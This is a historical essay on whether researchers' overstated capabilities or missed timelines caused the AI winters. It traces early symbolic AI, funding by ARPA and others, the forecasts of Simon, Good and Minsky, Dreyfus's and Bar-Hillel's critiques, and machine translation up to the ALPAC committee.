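# Did overstated abilities or mistaken timelines cause the AI winters?

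## The two AI winters and the two explanations

An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced interest in and funding for artificial intelligence research. Most histories count two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began around 1987 and lasted well into the 1990s. Both came after years in which researchers promised a great deal and sponsors funded them because of those promises. Explanations of what went wrong differ. Researchers may have overstated what their methods could do, or they may have had sound goals and workable methods but misjudged how long the work would take.

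### AI research and its sponsors, 1956–1993

The field got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. John McCarthy, a young Dartmouth mathematician, and three colleagues had proposed it on the conjecture that a machine could be made to simulate any feature of intelligence that was described precisely enough. Officers of the Rockefeller Foundation had doubts but granted $7,500, according to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's 1999 history of computing research.

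Most of the founders worked in the style now called symbolic AI, which dominated the field until the 1990s. Its programs use hand-written rules to manipulate symbols that stand for things like logical formulas or chess positions, and search for a sequence of steps that reaches a goal. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) credits one of the first such programs, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, with proofs of 38 of the 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. A rival line of work trained networks of simulated neurons. The best known was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built to adjust itself after each mistake. Many of the founders hoped this work would lead to human-level AI, a machine with roughly the general abilities of a person.

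Search suffers from combinatorial explosion, meaning that the number of possible sequences of steps grows so fast with the length of a plan that a program cannot try them all. If there are ten choices at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans and a hundred billion billion possible twenty-step plans. Early researchers commonly assumed, according to Toosi and colleagues, that going from toy problems to real ones only required faster hardware and more memory. That assumption was dangerous for a method that relied on search alone, because with ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further.

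In the 1950s, most US funding for AI came from the Air Force and Navy. From 1962 into the 1990s, most of it came from ARPA, the American defence research agency (DARPA from the early 1970s). The historian Thomas Haigh describes ARPA giving grants to well-connected groups without formal competitive review or a commitment to deliver anything specific (*There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Communications of the ACM, 2023).

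During the 1970s attention moved from general reasoning towards expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human experts to a narrow task such as diagnosing blood infections. Companies bought these in the 1980s, often with Lisp machines, costly workstations built to run Lisp, the field's main programming language. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) reports estimates that corporate spending reached about $1 billion in 1985. US federal spending on AI also rose, from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. That figure includes Strategic Computing, a ten-year DARPA programme. Japan, Britain and the European Community also started large programmes.

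Haigh has a good account of why the field was so exposed. A handful of laboratories did most of the early work, they needed expensive computers, and for decades they produced little that a company would want to buy. So the health of the field depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. When those sponsors lost patience, the cuts came in bursts:

- 1966: American agencies stopped paying for machine translation after ALPAC, a scientific advisory committee, issued a damning review.
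- 1973–74: In Britain, a sceptical survey by the mathematician James Lighthill gave the government its basis for ending support for AI at all but two universities. In the United States, Congress had pressed the military to pay only for research of direct military use, and DARPA moved away from open-ended work. Accounts differ on how much money the big laboratories actually lost.
- 1987–88: Buyers deserted Lisp machines for cheaper general-purpose workstations. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, and it then shifted its computing money towards numerical work.
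- Early 1990s: Many companies abandoned their expert systems, and Japan's programme ended without reaching its original goals. DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for some of its basic AI research, fell from $35 million a year in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

Historians disagree about when the winters began and ended. Muehlhauser (2016), who compared the standard histories for Open Philanthropy, found that some start the earlier winter around 1973, while the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson called the decade from 1975 "boomtimes". Toosi and colleagues place the first major cuts in the late 1960s. Haigh argues that there was no winter in the 1970s and that the slump after the 1980s lasted two decades. Historians who start the first winter in 1966 tend to focus on the failure of machine translation, while those who start it in 1973 tend to focus on Lighthill and Congress.

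### What a promise contains

A capability claim is about what a system or method can do or will be able to do. A timeline claim is about when an ability or a usable system will exist. Suppose a researcher promises a sponsor, "This program will translate any Russian paper within five years." The capability claim is that the program will translate any Russian paper, and the timeline claim is that it will do so within five years.

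If the program manages it in the fourth year, the researcher was right about both the ability and the date. If the team keeps working along the same lines and succeeds in year twelve, the researcher was right about the ability but wrong about the date. If the team delivers a finished program on schedule in the fifth year, but it can handle only chemistry papers and no further work widens its range, the researcher was right about the date but overstated the ability. If the team delivers that same chemistry-only program in year twelve, the researcher was wrong about both.

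The words "this program" also matter. Suppose that forty years later other people build a machine that can translate any Russian paper, using a quite different method. A promise about computers in general would then have come true thirty-five years late, but the promise about this program would still be false.

When the sponsor reviews the project at the end of year five, the program translates some papers and fails on others. A slow success and a permanent failure would look the same at this stage. Only later results could distinguish them, and there may be none if the sponsor stops paying. A funding cut therefore prevents the project from producing some of the evidence that would show whether the cut was justified.

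Most promises claim both an ability and a date, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. Sponsors budget by the year, so a researcher who wants money has reason to name a date or at least hint at one. A promise without a date is safer because there is no deadline to miss. In 1977 McCarthy was quoted as saying that future AI work needed conceptual breakthroughs and that "it'll take five to 500 years", a forecast no sponsor could have held him to. A promise is also safer when it is vague about the ability. "Useful results within five years" has a deadline, but almost any result would meet it.

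Even the people involved tended not to distinguish overstated abilities from mistaken timelines. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), a history of AI in America told through its promises, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who recalled that researchers' first promises to ARPA "had been much too optimistic". He could mean too optimistic about what the programs would do or about when they would do it, and much of the testimony about the winters is ambiguous in the same way.

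### The capability explanation

According to the capability explanation, support collapsed because the methods could not do what researchers claimed. In the strongest version of this explanation, the deadline is irrelevant because the same methods would have failed even with another twenty years.

The perceptron is the cleanest example. A perceptron with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant $b$, and answers "yes" if the total $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero and "no" if it is below. Ask it to answer "yes" when exactly one input is 1 and the other is 0 (the function called XOR). Four conditions must then hold:

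$$b < 0,\qquad w_1 + b > 0,\qquad w_2 + b > 0,\qquad w_1 + w_2 + b < 0.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b$. Since $b$ is negative, $-b$ is positive, and the last condition fails. No weights work, so training cannot find any. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the limits of such devices in 1969, and money for neural networks soon dwindled. Their result covers only networks with a single layer, but many people took it as evidence against neural networks in general.

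Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, extend this line of thought to both winters. They distinguish three kinds of barrier: a model may be unable to represent the answer, the computation may be intractable, or the method may need more data than anyone has. A paradigm is in what they call a "winter regime" when at least two of these barriers limit it at once under realistic budgets. They write that the barriers made the leading approaches fragile but were never sufficient on their own to produce a winter.

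That caution is also right because one of their central theorems dates from 1992, so no sponsor could have acted on it in 1974 or 1987. The theorem shows that training even a network with two hidden units is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. It can explain why the demonstrations sponsors saw did not grow into products, but not why the money stopped in a particular year.

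Toosi and colleagues mainly blame exaggeration. They trace the first cuts to hype in the media and among the public, and to "false predictions and exaggerations by the experts". They also see a recurrent pattern in which promises aroused optimism and then "turned out to be exaggerated". They list technical causes behind the exaggeration, above all a failure to see that many real problems were intractable. This explanation is mostly about capability, but they also say that claims that AI "will solve any important problem soon" contributed to the first winter, and such claims concern both ability and timing.

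### The timeline explanation

On the timeline explanation, support collapsed because researchers promised to reach workable goals sooner than they could. In its strongest version, the goals were reachable and the work was making progress, but the sponsors left before it could succeed. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* lends this some support, describing long-term federal funding as especially important because some objectives "took much longer to realize than was originally anticipated". *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, gives the popular version, in which many people in 1956 predicted human-level machine intelligence within 20 years and a winter followed.

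Daniel Crevier summed up the view best in his 1993 history of the field, where he wrote that older researchers realized during the 1970s that "their schedule had been way ahead of reality". A schedule can be ahead of reality only if reality is moving in the same direction, so taken by itself the remark implies that the researchers were right about where the field was heading.

But Crevier also thought the techniques themselves were badly limited. In the preface to the same book, he wrote that those of the 1960s and early 1970s "would not be useful apart from dealing with carefully simplified problems in restricted areas". The timeline explanation is also hard to apply to both winters. Muehlhauser concludes that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow, commercially useful expert systems.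 If he is right, missed dates for human-level AI cannot explain the bust of the late 1980s, and a timeline explanation would have to rest on missed dates in promises about expert systems or military vehicles.

### Mixed accounts, and what to ask of each cut

Few authors defend either explanation alone. Senator blames the second winter both on expert systems that were brittle and expensive to maintain and on researchers who let excitement override careful analysis. According to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, expert systems were "a failure to meet expectations as much as a failure of technology", partly because the name implied too much.

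Some proposed causes fit neither explanation. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarizes a 2008 account by the computer scientist James Hendler, who traced the winter of the 1980s partly to American funding cuts a decade earlier and partly to fading recognition of what AI had achieved. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), in Communications of the ACM, adds the general budget cuts of the Reagan years. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) presents a model of a new technology spreading through a network, in which the investment cycle produces booms and busts, but acknowledges that economic dynamics alone did not cause the historical winters.

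With so many candidates, a verdict on "the winters" in general is worth little until one has looked at the separate cuts. For each of them a historian needs to know:

- What ability did the researchers claim, and for which method?
- What date did they attach to it, if any?
- What had they delivered when the money stopped?
- What reason did the sponsor give? Sponsors do not always publish their real reasons, but a stated complaint about lateness differs from a stated complaint that the thing will never work.
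- What other cause was at work, such as a new law, a shrinking budget or a cheaper rival product?
- Would the same methods have succeeded with more time? This question separates the two explanations most sharply, and it is the hardest to answer. Later success does not settle it, because people have sometimes reached the original goal by another route. The best speech recognition products of the 1990s, for example, owed more to statistics than to traditional AI.

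## The forecasts of Simon, Minsky and their colleagues, 1957–1970

People who blame the AI winters on broken promises usually have in mind a handful of forecasts that Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and a few others made between 1957 and 1970. Most readers meet these as single sentences, without the talks and essays around them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked many of them back to the originals, and in several cases the context changes what the forecast amounts to. These are the best known, with the year by which each would have to come true:

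| Forecast | Ability | Date attached | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion, proves an important new theorem and writes music that critics value | "Within ten years" | 1967 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Machines handle the whole range of problems that human minds do | "In a visible future" | No year |
| I. J. Good, 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972–1989 |
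| Simon, 1960 | Any work that a man can do | Within twenty years | 1980 |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" | No year |
| Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines, and science advances explosively | 1978, as a guess | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity | More probable than not in the twentieth century | 2000 |
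| Minsky, 1967 | "Few compartments of intellect" remain outside the machine's realm | "Within a generation" | 1990s |
| Good, 1970 | The same machine as in 1965 | About 1994, give or take ten years | 1984–2004 |
| Minsky, as Life magazine quoted him, 1970 | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person | Three to eight years | 1973–1978 |

### Simon's ten years and twenty years

At a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell. The society's members used mathematics to plan production and schedules. The talk was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) includes long extracts. Simon and Newell argued that operations research worked on well-structured problems, which can be put into numbers and solved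 by a known procedure, but that most executive decisions are ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has no formula for choosing good words. Simon told the audience that computers could now tackle such problems through heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer. In a passage that Myers quotes in *The Impact of Computers on Management*, he and Newell promised an advance into "the very core of managerial activity".

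He then made four predictions for the next ten years. Three were about what machines would be able to do in chess, mathematics and music. The fourth was that psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs or as qualitative statements about such programs. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists criticised the speech heavily, and so did mathematicians such as Richard Bellman.

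Simon correctly predicted that a computer would become chess champion, but he got the date wrong. A computer beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, and *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports Simon's own remark that he was off by a factor of four. His theorem-proving prediction was also late by decades. He had predicted only that "a digital computer" would do these things, without specifying the method.

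The talk also contains claims about methods, which are easy to overlook because they have no deadline. Simon said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that any large, fast computer could be programmed to show intuition and insight. He cited as evidence a program that learned to tell pictures of the letters O and A apart, one that designed small electric motors, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", a computer in Illinois that composed music in the style of Palestrina, and his and Newell's own Logic Theorist. He warned the audience that successful programs of this kind "are still very few".

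Simon overstated what the programs could do, and his mistaken date probably followed from that. Anyone who believed that a program for proving elementary theorems already had intuition would suppose that the only remaining work was to move to bigger problems and faster machines, so ten years would look reasonable. With a more modest view of the programs, Simon would have had little basis for naming any date.

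Simon's other famous forecast, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", comes from a 1960 essay. He wrote it for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of his business school at Carnegie, whose editors had asked him whether machines would manage the corporation. Langlois (2002) recounts in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon answered by describing the economy of 1985. The forecast appears in a passage on comparative advantage, the economists' principle that each task should go to whoever is relatively best at it. Simon thought people would keep jobs in rough surroundings, control of machinery such as earth-movers, some open-ended problem solving, and face-to-face services. Because of this passage, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI.

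Even in context, Simon's claim about what machines could do was as broad as its reputation. The context corrects only the idea that he expected people to have nothing left to do. He began the sentence about what machines could do with "Technologically", and the one about what people would go on doing with "Economically". The second relies on comparative advantage, which holds even when one party is better at everything. Suppose a machine processes a hundred invoices while a clerk processes ten, and clears two plots of rough ground while a labourer clears one. As long as machines are scarce, it makes economic sense to put them on the invoices and leave the ground to people. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Simon claiming in the same year that the technical capability to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" was "much less than 25 years" away, and that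 the brain's problem-solving abilities would be duplicated within a decade.

Langlois thinks the forecast about jobs has held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known predictions about progress in AI. This is possible because the division of labour depends on where the machines' lead over people is largest, and Simon could be right about that while misjudging how large the lead would be in any area.

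Retellings have also shifted the dates. *The Logic Theorist and its children*, for example, dates a Simon forecast for 1985 to the late 1960s, which makes the time he allowed look several years shorter than it was.

### Good and Minsky

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good published more dated forecasts than anyone else in the period. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and then one with that of "the baby Newton" for a little more money. They could educate this machine and ask it to design a better one, and science would then advance explosively. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and put the cost at $10^{8.7 \pm 1.0}$ dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million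 to $5 billion. The figure was so high because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches, though he thought that faster electronic parts might make it an overestimate.

Good thought that programming alone might not be enough, and that engineers might need to build machines with partly random, brain-like networks and train them much as people train a baby. His forecast therefore did not rest on symbolic AI. He also said that he might be wrong and that machines might turn out to be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, though he considered it "odds on" that they would not be limited to this. In 1959 he predicted an artificial brain in twenty years, and in 1970 he predicted an ultraintelligent machine in twenty-four years.

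Minsky's published forecasts are looser. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime". He was 33 and lived until 2016, so the forecast allowed more than half a century even if it covered only his own lifetime. His 1967 forecast is firmer, since he was "convinced" of it and set a limit of a generation, or about 25 to 30 years. He supported it by citing programs that played games and learned to play them, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language.

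In a 1961 panel discussion with John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if properly programmed. He doubted that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Minsky's claim was about ability, and it was of little use to a research director without a date.

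The only evidence of John McCarthy's forecasts in these years is second-hand. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the "then-plausible" aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy recalled in 2006 that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought".

### The quotation in Life

The most extreme forecast of the period is also the least trustworthy. Life magazine published Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, in its 20 November issue. ARPA had funded the research since 1966, according to Engadget (2014). Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would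 read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Darrach added that other researchers thought the timetable somewhat wishful and that "Give us 15 years" was a common remark, but that all agreed such a machine would come.

Minsky vehemently denied having said it as soon as he saw the article, according to the historian Daniel Crevier, and Pamela McCorduck, another historian, mentions a long written rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". He also said that the laboratory was switching computers during Darrach's visits and never demonstrated anything for him. Yet Darrach describes following the robot down a corridor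 and watching it push a ramp up to a platform, drive up the ramp and knock a block off the platform.

Other parts of the article are wrong. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and instructions, could travel about the moon for months and lay plank bridges over crevices. Crevier commented that the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

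Minsky is not a neutral witness either. Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later said that he had believed in "realism", his term for a version of McCarthy's "five to 500 years", but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that line before 1981. In Minsky's favour, he objected at once, years before the deadline, so he was not backing out of a date he had missed. Three to eight years is also far shorter than the "generation" he had put in print in 1967. Even Darrach reports that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes, an unlikely project for someone who expected a machine to read Shakespeare by 1973.

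So the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, and so is "give us 15 years," which also depends on Darrach's notes. The article is good evidence of what a mass readership was told about AI in 1970, including Darrach's claim that "the people in the Pentagon" were paying most of the bill.

### The 1972 poll and the doubters

Two years later, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence answered a poll on when a computing system would show intelligence at adult human level. The Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie reported the results in *Nature*, in "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" (1973). Of the respondents, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose between 20 and 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

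Simon's 1960 forecast of twenty years would therefore have put him in roughly the most optimistic quarter of the field in 1972. The median respondent to the poll chose fifty years, which pointed to 2022, according to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*. The same article compares the 63 answers to this question with the eleven other pre-1980 forecasts in a widely used collection. If the two groups disagree, the famous forecasters are the outliers. The poll is also hard to reconcile with Darrach's account, in which fifteen years was the common estimate in the field.

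AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that almost nothing is known about how the 1972 poll was conducted, or even whether Michie ran it himself. Respondents had few options to choose from, and nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. More seriously, the poll came fifteen years after Simon's talk, and some respondents may have been more hopeful in 1960. It therefore shows that Simon's schedule was unusual by the time of the cuts, but not that it had always been. More than half the respondents were also too optimistic, giving dates that have now passed without human-level AI.

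Michie thought there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress. He separated two questions that Simon had treated as one: when researchers could build a "working model" of an intelligent system, and how long it would then take to reach near-human performance. He listed seven abilities for such a model, including planning, recovering from mistakes and learning from past failures. Each already appeared in some experimental program, and he expected complete models "at the most primitive level" before long. He considered generalizing from examples the most central ability, but it was also the one researchers understood least.

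Doubters had also spoken up much earlier. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed. In 1963 he expected "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but he put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future" and said they might never come. Muehlhauser found that most early publications in the field contain no forecast of how soon such machines would come. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so the published forecasts over-represent optimists.

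Muehlhauser concludes that hype about AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, and that some founders did expect human-level machines within a couple of decades, but that people commonly exaggerate the story when they retell it. His evidence of exaggeration is good for the Life article and the range of opinion, but weaker for Simon's 1960 essay, for the reasons above. By his own account the study was incomplete and unsystematic. He read some of the histories, skimmed others, and never got to one of the largest, Margaret Boden's. He also did not collect funding figures, so his study is much better evidence of what researchers forecast than of whether the forecasts cost them money.

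### Dreyfus's objection to the methods

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the optimists' approach, a separate complaint from slow progress. Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Simon led a new AI programme, learned of Dreyfus through his brother Stuart and hired him to evaluate the programme. He concluded that their programs solved certain specific problems but gave no insight into intelligence itself, and that the researchers were on completely the wrong track.

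In the published paper, Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, identified an assumption behind the optimism: that intelligent activities differ only in how complex they are. Anyone who accepts it can treat a program that solves simple puzzles as a first step towards everything else. Dreyfus denied it. Dreyfus argued that people process information in three ways that programs leave out:

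- Fringe consciousness is awareness of a background without attending to each item in it, as when a chess player senses that one corner of the board matters before examining any moves there.
- Essence/accident discrimination is telling the features that matter in a situation from those that merely happen to be present.
- Ambiguity tolerance is getting by with meanings that are not fully fixed, such as the meaning of "they" in a sentence whose context settles it.

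He divided intelligent activity into four types and held that only the two that do not need these abilities could be programmed. He thought significant progress on the others would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing prototype.

Dreyfus's objection was a capability explanation written years before the winters. If he was right, more time would not have helped Simon's approach, which would have failed on the harder tasks in 1980 or 2000 just as it did in 1967. Dreyfus often sounded as if he were claiming that machines could never think, but his claim was narrower. Muehlhauser notes that he used "digital computer" loosely and elsewhere made clear that he meant a digital computer running the programming techniques of the day. His objection is wrong if taken literally, since today's neural networks run on digital computers,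 but it holds up much better as a claim about hand-written rules and search.

Opinion on the paper remains divided. McCorduck's history leaves the impression that Dreyfus was badly misinformed and that researchers were right to ignore him. Muehlhauser expected to agree, but when he read the original he found the critique largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". In *AI prediction case study 2*, Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues also credit Dreyfus with insight but describe his paper as famously combative, a tone that did not help it get a fair hearing. Papert drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, whose contents list includes a chapter headed "Liars?", with sections on whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties and whether he had implied that his prediction was nearly realized. By the late 1960s the forecasts had become a matter of personal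 honesty, which made it harder to discuss the methods calmly.

### Did any sponsor rely on the forecasts?

The forecasts appeared at a banquet and in an anniversary volume, a collection of scientists' speculations and a popular magazine. If sponsors had funded AI because of these dates and stopped when the dates passed, one would expect to find the forecasts in proposals, contracts or sponsors' own explanations instead. Simon's business school also had sponsors before he made any of these forecasts; the encyclopedia article *Computer Science* names RAND, the Ford Foundation, the Air Force and the Navy as its main sources of funds in its first five years. ARPA did not ask its favoured laboratories for specific deliverables, so its officers had no contractual date to hold them to.

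One officer, J. C. R. Licklider, did have a forecast in mind, and it was cautious. In 1960, before he became the first head of ARPA's computing office, he published a paper about people and computers working closely together. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking "of military significance". He allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, then added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He was arguing for spending on the period before machines could think for themselves, and his case did not require that period to be short. But the 1980 estimate was as early as Simon's, though for a narrower ability, and it came from a group advising a military sponsor, so not all official expectations were cautious.

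RAND sought outside criticism when it hired Dreyfus, but ARPA began funding Shakey the year after his paper appeared. Muehlhauser guesses that an analyst working for a major funder in those years could have discounted the optimists. With under fifteen hours of reading, and conversations mostly with people like Simon and Minsky, he might have shared their optimism himself. After forty hours, he thinks he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that his guess benefits from hindsight, but the sceptical material was available at the time.

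The forecasts' due dates complicate any simple explanation of the cuts. None of the dated forecasts in the table had expired when American agencies gave up on machine translation in 1966. By the cuts of 1973–74, the only ones due or overdue were Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions, Simon's claim that the brain's problem-solving would be duplicated within a decade, and, if Moravec remembered it correctly, McCarthy's goal for Stanford. Simon's twenty-year forecast had six years left, and Minsky's forecast of a generation had two decades.

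Some evidence points the other way. Moravec recalled researchers making over-optimistic promises to ARPA, their sponsor, and these dealings were more private than banquet speeches and mattered more. Haigh argues that the field depended on persuading a few sponsors that success was imminent, which suggests that public optimism helped the field even where no one signed anything because of it. Sponsors can also lose faith before a deadline passes. Reviewers made the clearest use of old promises. Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1973) compared the field's results with what its researchers had once promised. Pierce, who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait, later chaired the committee that reported on machine translation in 1966.

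## Machine translation and the ALPAC report of 1966

Simon and Good made their forecasts in speeches and essays, but the man who named a date for machine translation was also seeking a grant. Machine translation is therefore a better test of whether researchers lost funding because of missed promises. The case begins with a demonstration in January 1954 and ends with a committee report in November 1966, after which American agencies spent little on translation research for about twenty years.

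### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Roman letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions almost at once. The *New York Times* reported the demonstration on its front page the next day. Léon Dostert, who headed Georgetown University's language institute and had designed the simultaneous interpretation system for the Nuremberg trials, had arranged it with IBM. He had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic, but came back convinced that the field needed to show a working machine.

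*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a system with six grammar rules and a dictionary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately. Each item had one or two English equivalents and some code numbers. Following the rules, the computer checked the codes of neighbouring items, then chose between the two equivalents or swapped two neighbouring words. For example, "magnitude of angle" is *vyelyichyina ugla* in the team's spelling. The stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal". The code for the ending *-a* pointed to "angle", while the code for *-ya* would have pointed to "coal". The ending *-a* then supplied the word "of", and another rule moved "of" in front of "angle".

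The linguist Paul Garvin, who wrote the rules, had avoided most of what makes Russian hard for a machine. The sixty-odd sentences included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and almost every verb was in the third person. The dictionary listed "is determined" as a single item, so the program needed no grammar of verbs. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and varied a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "TNT is prepared out of coal". About twenty were on other subjects, including law, military affairs and geometry, and reporters preferred to quote these. Hutchins judges that the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns with a larger dictionary. Garvin had devised the entries and codes for the other subjects to fit those particular sentences.

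The program did generate the English from its rules, but each new subject showed only that somebody had prepared a few more sentences. The audience could easily mistake its handling of chemistry, law and geometry for a sign of general ability.

According to the *Christian Science Monitor*, Dostert said that "five, perhaps three, years hence" translation by computer in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact", which meant between 1957 and 1959. The *New York Herald Tribune* also reported a forecast that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, though nobody knows whether the wording was Dostert's. On those figures, the vocabulary would grow eightyfold and the rules only about seventeenfold. A three-to-five-year schedule makes sense only if the method scales about that well, so the predicted date depended on a claim about the method's ability.

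The method did not scale. Georgetown got its first grant in June 1956, with money from the CIA, apparently because the Soviet Union had taken up machine translation. The new team studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and dropped it.

### Bar-Hillel's pen and box

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, believed that in 1952 he had probably been the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had 200 to 250 full-time workers and spent about $3 million a year, half of it American. That autumn he visited almost all the major American groups. In February 1959 he told one of the military sponsors, the US Office of Naval Research, that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable aim (*Report on the State of Machine Translation*).

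A longer version of his survey appeared as *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). In it he described a strong feeling among researchers that a working system was "just around the corner", and called this feeling an illusion. They had solved many problems quickly, but these were the simplest ones.

Bar-Hillel gave his main argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose between them. Readers know at once that John's pen is a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, but this is a fact about the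 sizes of things, which dictionaries and grammars don't contain.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a machine could settle any ambiguity by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already understand what the words are about. A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appears nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen", where it means an enclosure, wrong.

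Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that one could give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and the facts people know are endless. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

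The first half of the argument is very strong, because translating arbitrary text requires knowledge of the world. The second half, that no "imaginable" program could have that knowledge, is mostly assertion, and later systems that learned from huge amounts of text have made it outdated. But it fairly described every program that anyone was building in 1960.

This objection is about ability, not timing. Ten more years of adding grammar rules and dictionary entries would not have told a machine how big a toy box is. Bar-Hillel sometimes ruled out success only for the "foreseeable future" and once ruled it out "altogether", but his argument contains no date.

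Bar-Hillel also explained why sensible people expected success so soon. A program that cuts the possible renderings of a twenty-word sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty seems to have done most of the job. He called this mistake the "80% fallacy", a phrase he borrowed. He argued that the remaining fifth would take many times the effort of the first four-fifths, and that a few per cent would stay out of reach. On this account, the researchers underestimated the time needed because they misjudged which abilities were still missing.

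Bar-Hillel wanted sponsors to keep funding machine translation, but for systems in which a human post-editor corrects the output. He thought these had a serious chance of becoming commercially practical. He also warned against programs that print smooth, grammatical English containing mistakes that readers would have no cue to notice. Oettinger (1963), who worked on translation at Harvard, broadly agreed with the critique and blamed "overzealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain and wishful thinking among potential users.

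### What the committee measured

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), acting also for the Department of Defense and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Labs. Its members included linguists, a psychologist and a computer scientist. Two members, Oettinger and David Hays of RAND, had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

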